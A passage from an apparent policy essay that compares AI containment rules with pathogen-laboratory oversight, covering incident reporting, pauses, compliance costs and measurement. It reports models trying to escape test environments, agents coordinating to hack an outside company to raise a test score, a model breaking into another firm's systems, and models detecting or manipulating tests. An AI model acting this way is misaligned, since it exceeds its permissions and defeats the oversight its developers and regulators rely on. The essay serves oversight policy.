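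The breach gives less support to the idea that fear of punishment suppresses reports, because OpenAI did report it, though late, and gave a different reason for the delay. The laboratory evidence for the idea is moderate. Some institutions told the inspector general that they feared the consequences of reporting, and reports rose as referrals for investigation became rarer, though CDC was also publicizing the duty to report. Canada's limited protection from prosecution for people who report is a good model, but concealment should still carry a heavy penalty, as it did for Texas A&M.

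Reporting the total number of tests alongside the number of incidents has the strongest support. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an evaluator would consider problematic. That number is hard to interpret because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and some of those tests try to provoke misbehavior. If a company ran 500,000 tests and its models misbehaved in 2 percent, it would have 10,000 incidents. The cases also ranged from failed attempts to the Hugging Face hack, and most were not known to have caused harm.

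Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in adversarial experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. This is the only usable rate Anthropic published, and it is little evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work, for which a company would need to publish a separate rate. A regulator should require every company to publish, because otherwise a company that looks hard for misbehavior and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. Similarly, when the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick began recording pinholes in gloves, its incident rate rose almost fivefold even though possible exposures fell.

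Secrecy has drawbacks too. An activist group exposed the Texas A&M infection through a public records request, but California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will instead publish a yearly summary without company names. Because there are only a handful of developers, readers may guess which one was involved in an incident, so officials may be tempted to leave out useful details. Naming the company after a fixed delay would avoid this.

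### Public money, bans and the cost of compliance

Conditions on federal funding would be a poor basis for AI rules, because the American policies on enhanced pathogens did not cover most privately funded research, and nearly all frontier AI development is private. Government contracts give officials some leverage, but a company can decline a contract. This conclusion is among the firmest because it depends on how the funding rules work rather than on accident data.

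Voluntary commitments have a related weakness. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore dropped its promise to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. It may still promise to delay, depending on whether it has a clear lead and on what its competitors do. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the September accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes two proposals that go further, a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published in June and a bipartisan bill drafted by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

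An AI containment regime should avoid broad bans. The 2025 order held up tuberculosis research for at least 16 months. A similar ban on AI that can deceive people or break into computers would stop much of the research on preventing those things, because that research needs AI with these abilities, just as work on drug resistance needs resistant bacteria. The evidence that broad wording hinders research is fairly good, but its benefit is unknown because nobody has established how many of the paused projects were dangerous.

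A narrow pause is easier to defend than a broad one. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. The pause covered one activity at one company, but OpenAI alone would decide when to resume. A pause imposed by law should name the activity, exempt safety research, and lapse on a set date unless officials renew it in public. The 2014 funding pause had no end date and lasted three years.

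The University of California eased the burden on its chemists by helping to pay for compliance. Pathogen laboratories often paid out of their research budgets, and some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for dangerous agents. Small AI developers might need help paying for compliance, and Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. The largest AI companies do not need the help. Anthropic's draft share prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion.

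The regulator needs money more than anyone else does. The number of CDC inspectors did not keep up with the growth in laboratories after 2001. AI is growing faster than laboratories did, and people who can inspect it can earn high salaries elsewhere. A fee that rises with the computing power a developer uses would let the inspectorate grow with its workload. The evidence that underfunding weakened laboratory oversight is only moderate, since GAO found no evaluation of its effects, but slow inspection reports were an obvious sign.

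### Where the analogy fails

The first difference is that model weights are much easier to copy than pathogens. Someone who steals a pathogen must keep it alive and know how to grow it, while weights can be copied perfectly with almost no effort. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a license to possess it becomes meaningless on the day of release. A laboratory can end a hazard by destroying its cultures, but a developer that deletes its weights does not remove the copies others hold. The decision to publish weights therefore matters more than any later control.

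Models can also look for weak points in their containment, which bacteria do not do. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. AI executives told Mills that models sometimes get past guardrails with techniques that may never have occurred to a human, so a checklist of barriers is less useful for AI than for a laboratory. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A good inspection result would then be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a laboratory, because plague bacteria behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. Plague is also much the same organism it was in 2003, but a developer replaces its best model every few months, and the old model's safety record may not apply to the new one.

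The six signatory developers are far easier to inspect than 230 registered institutions. But each is wealthy and more powerful than any university, and a regulator that must rely on them for expertise may find it hard to stay independent. Six is also too few for most statistical comparisons.

The greatest difference between AI and dangerous-pathogen research is that AI companies intend the public to use their products, while a BSL-4 laboratory is built to keep pathogens in. More than a billion people use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model's safety depends on how and where people use it, so tests of the model alone cannot settle whether it is safe. On that view, a containment level assigned to a model measures the wrong thing. The rules for medicines or cars may be a better guide for AI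 products in public use, because they assume that people will use the product and provide for monitoring the results.

Defenders of the levels can argue, without relying on the biology, that the levels settle in advance what a developer must do once a model exists, at a time when less money is at stake. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with acting as a "forcing function" that got work done on time, but this is the company's assessment of itself. Its decision to drop fixed controls for future levels also weakens the case, because a promise to make a good argument binds a developer less tightly than a promise to install particular safeguards.

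The analogy to pathogen laboratories fits best where AI companies train and test unreleased models internally. The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face hack both came from such work, and both were containment failures in the ordinary sense. Nolan reported that by August, Meta had become the third large developer to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during testing. Lessons about barriers, near misses and inspections apply far more reliably to this work than to a chatbot with a billion users.

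### Measuring from the start

Nobody measured a baseline before the select agent rules. AI companies have an advantage because their systems can record what models do. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching activity that was two months old. If developers preserve their logs, an outside team can use the same search method to count incidents in samples from before and after a rule. Any AI containment regime should therefore start by requiring developers to keep logs, with protection for users' private data. Anthropic already plans to collect and keep logs of all its critical development work.

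Introducing the rules in stages would provide the comparison group that studies of the pathogen rules lacked. The accord sets the same deadlines for all six companies, as the 2003 rules did for everyone they covered. Starting three companies early, chosen at random, would help only a little. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the rules had no effect, the three early starters would improve more than all the others one time in 20. Any weaker result would be too likely to occur by chance to show that the rules worked.

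It would be better to randomize within companies. A large developer runs many separate projects that use AI agents and could randomly choose which get a new form of monitoring first. With 100 projects in each group, a moderate effect would be visible within months. Projects with better monitoring will report more incidents, so the outcome must be measured independently of the monitoring. Outside evaluators could do this by searching both groups' logs afterward. If they suspected that a safeguard was urgently needed, they could stop the comparison early, as doctors do in drug trials.

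AI regulators can also estimate how many incidents go undetected. Nobody knew what share of laboratory accidents led to a report, but AI testers can stage incidents without telling the people who run a company's monitoring, then count how many are caught. Suppose they stage 200 and the monitoring catches 120, or 60 percent. If it also catches 30 real incidents in a million hours of agents' work, the true number is probably nearer 50. The estimate fails if real incidents are harder to detect than staged ones, which is likely if a model is trying to hide its actions, so testers should make the staged incidents as varied and hard to detect as they can.

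AI testing is large enough to make some rare events measurable for the first time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in 100,000 ends in an escape, a company needs 300,000 runs without an escape. Large developers already run tests on that scale, whereas American laboratories would need 130 years to rule out a comparable risk of an outbreak. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that models do not behave better when they detect a test. Companies would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

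A useful annual return would fit on a page. Each developer would give the hours its agents worked, the number of adversarial and ordinary test runs, the number of incidents in each type of run, by severity, the share of staged incidents its monitoring detected, and the number of people and agents with access to model weights. It would also give the median time from an incident to its discovery, and from discovery to the first report. Canada already publishes the median delay for its laboratory incident reports, which was five days in 2024.

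Officials should also write down in advance what they expect a rule to achieve. HHS gave no numerical forecast for Tier 1, so nobody could later say that the rule had fallen short. An AI regulator could forecast, for example, that new monitoring will halve the time to detect an intrusion, and set a date for an independent evaluator to publish the result.
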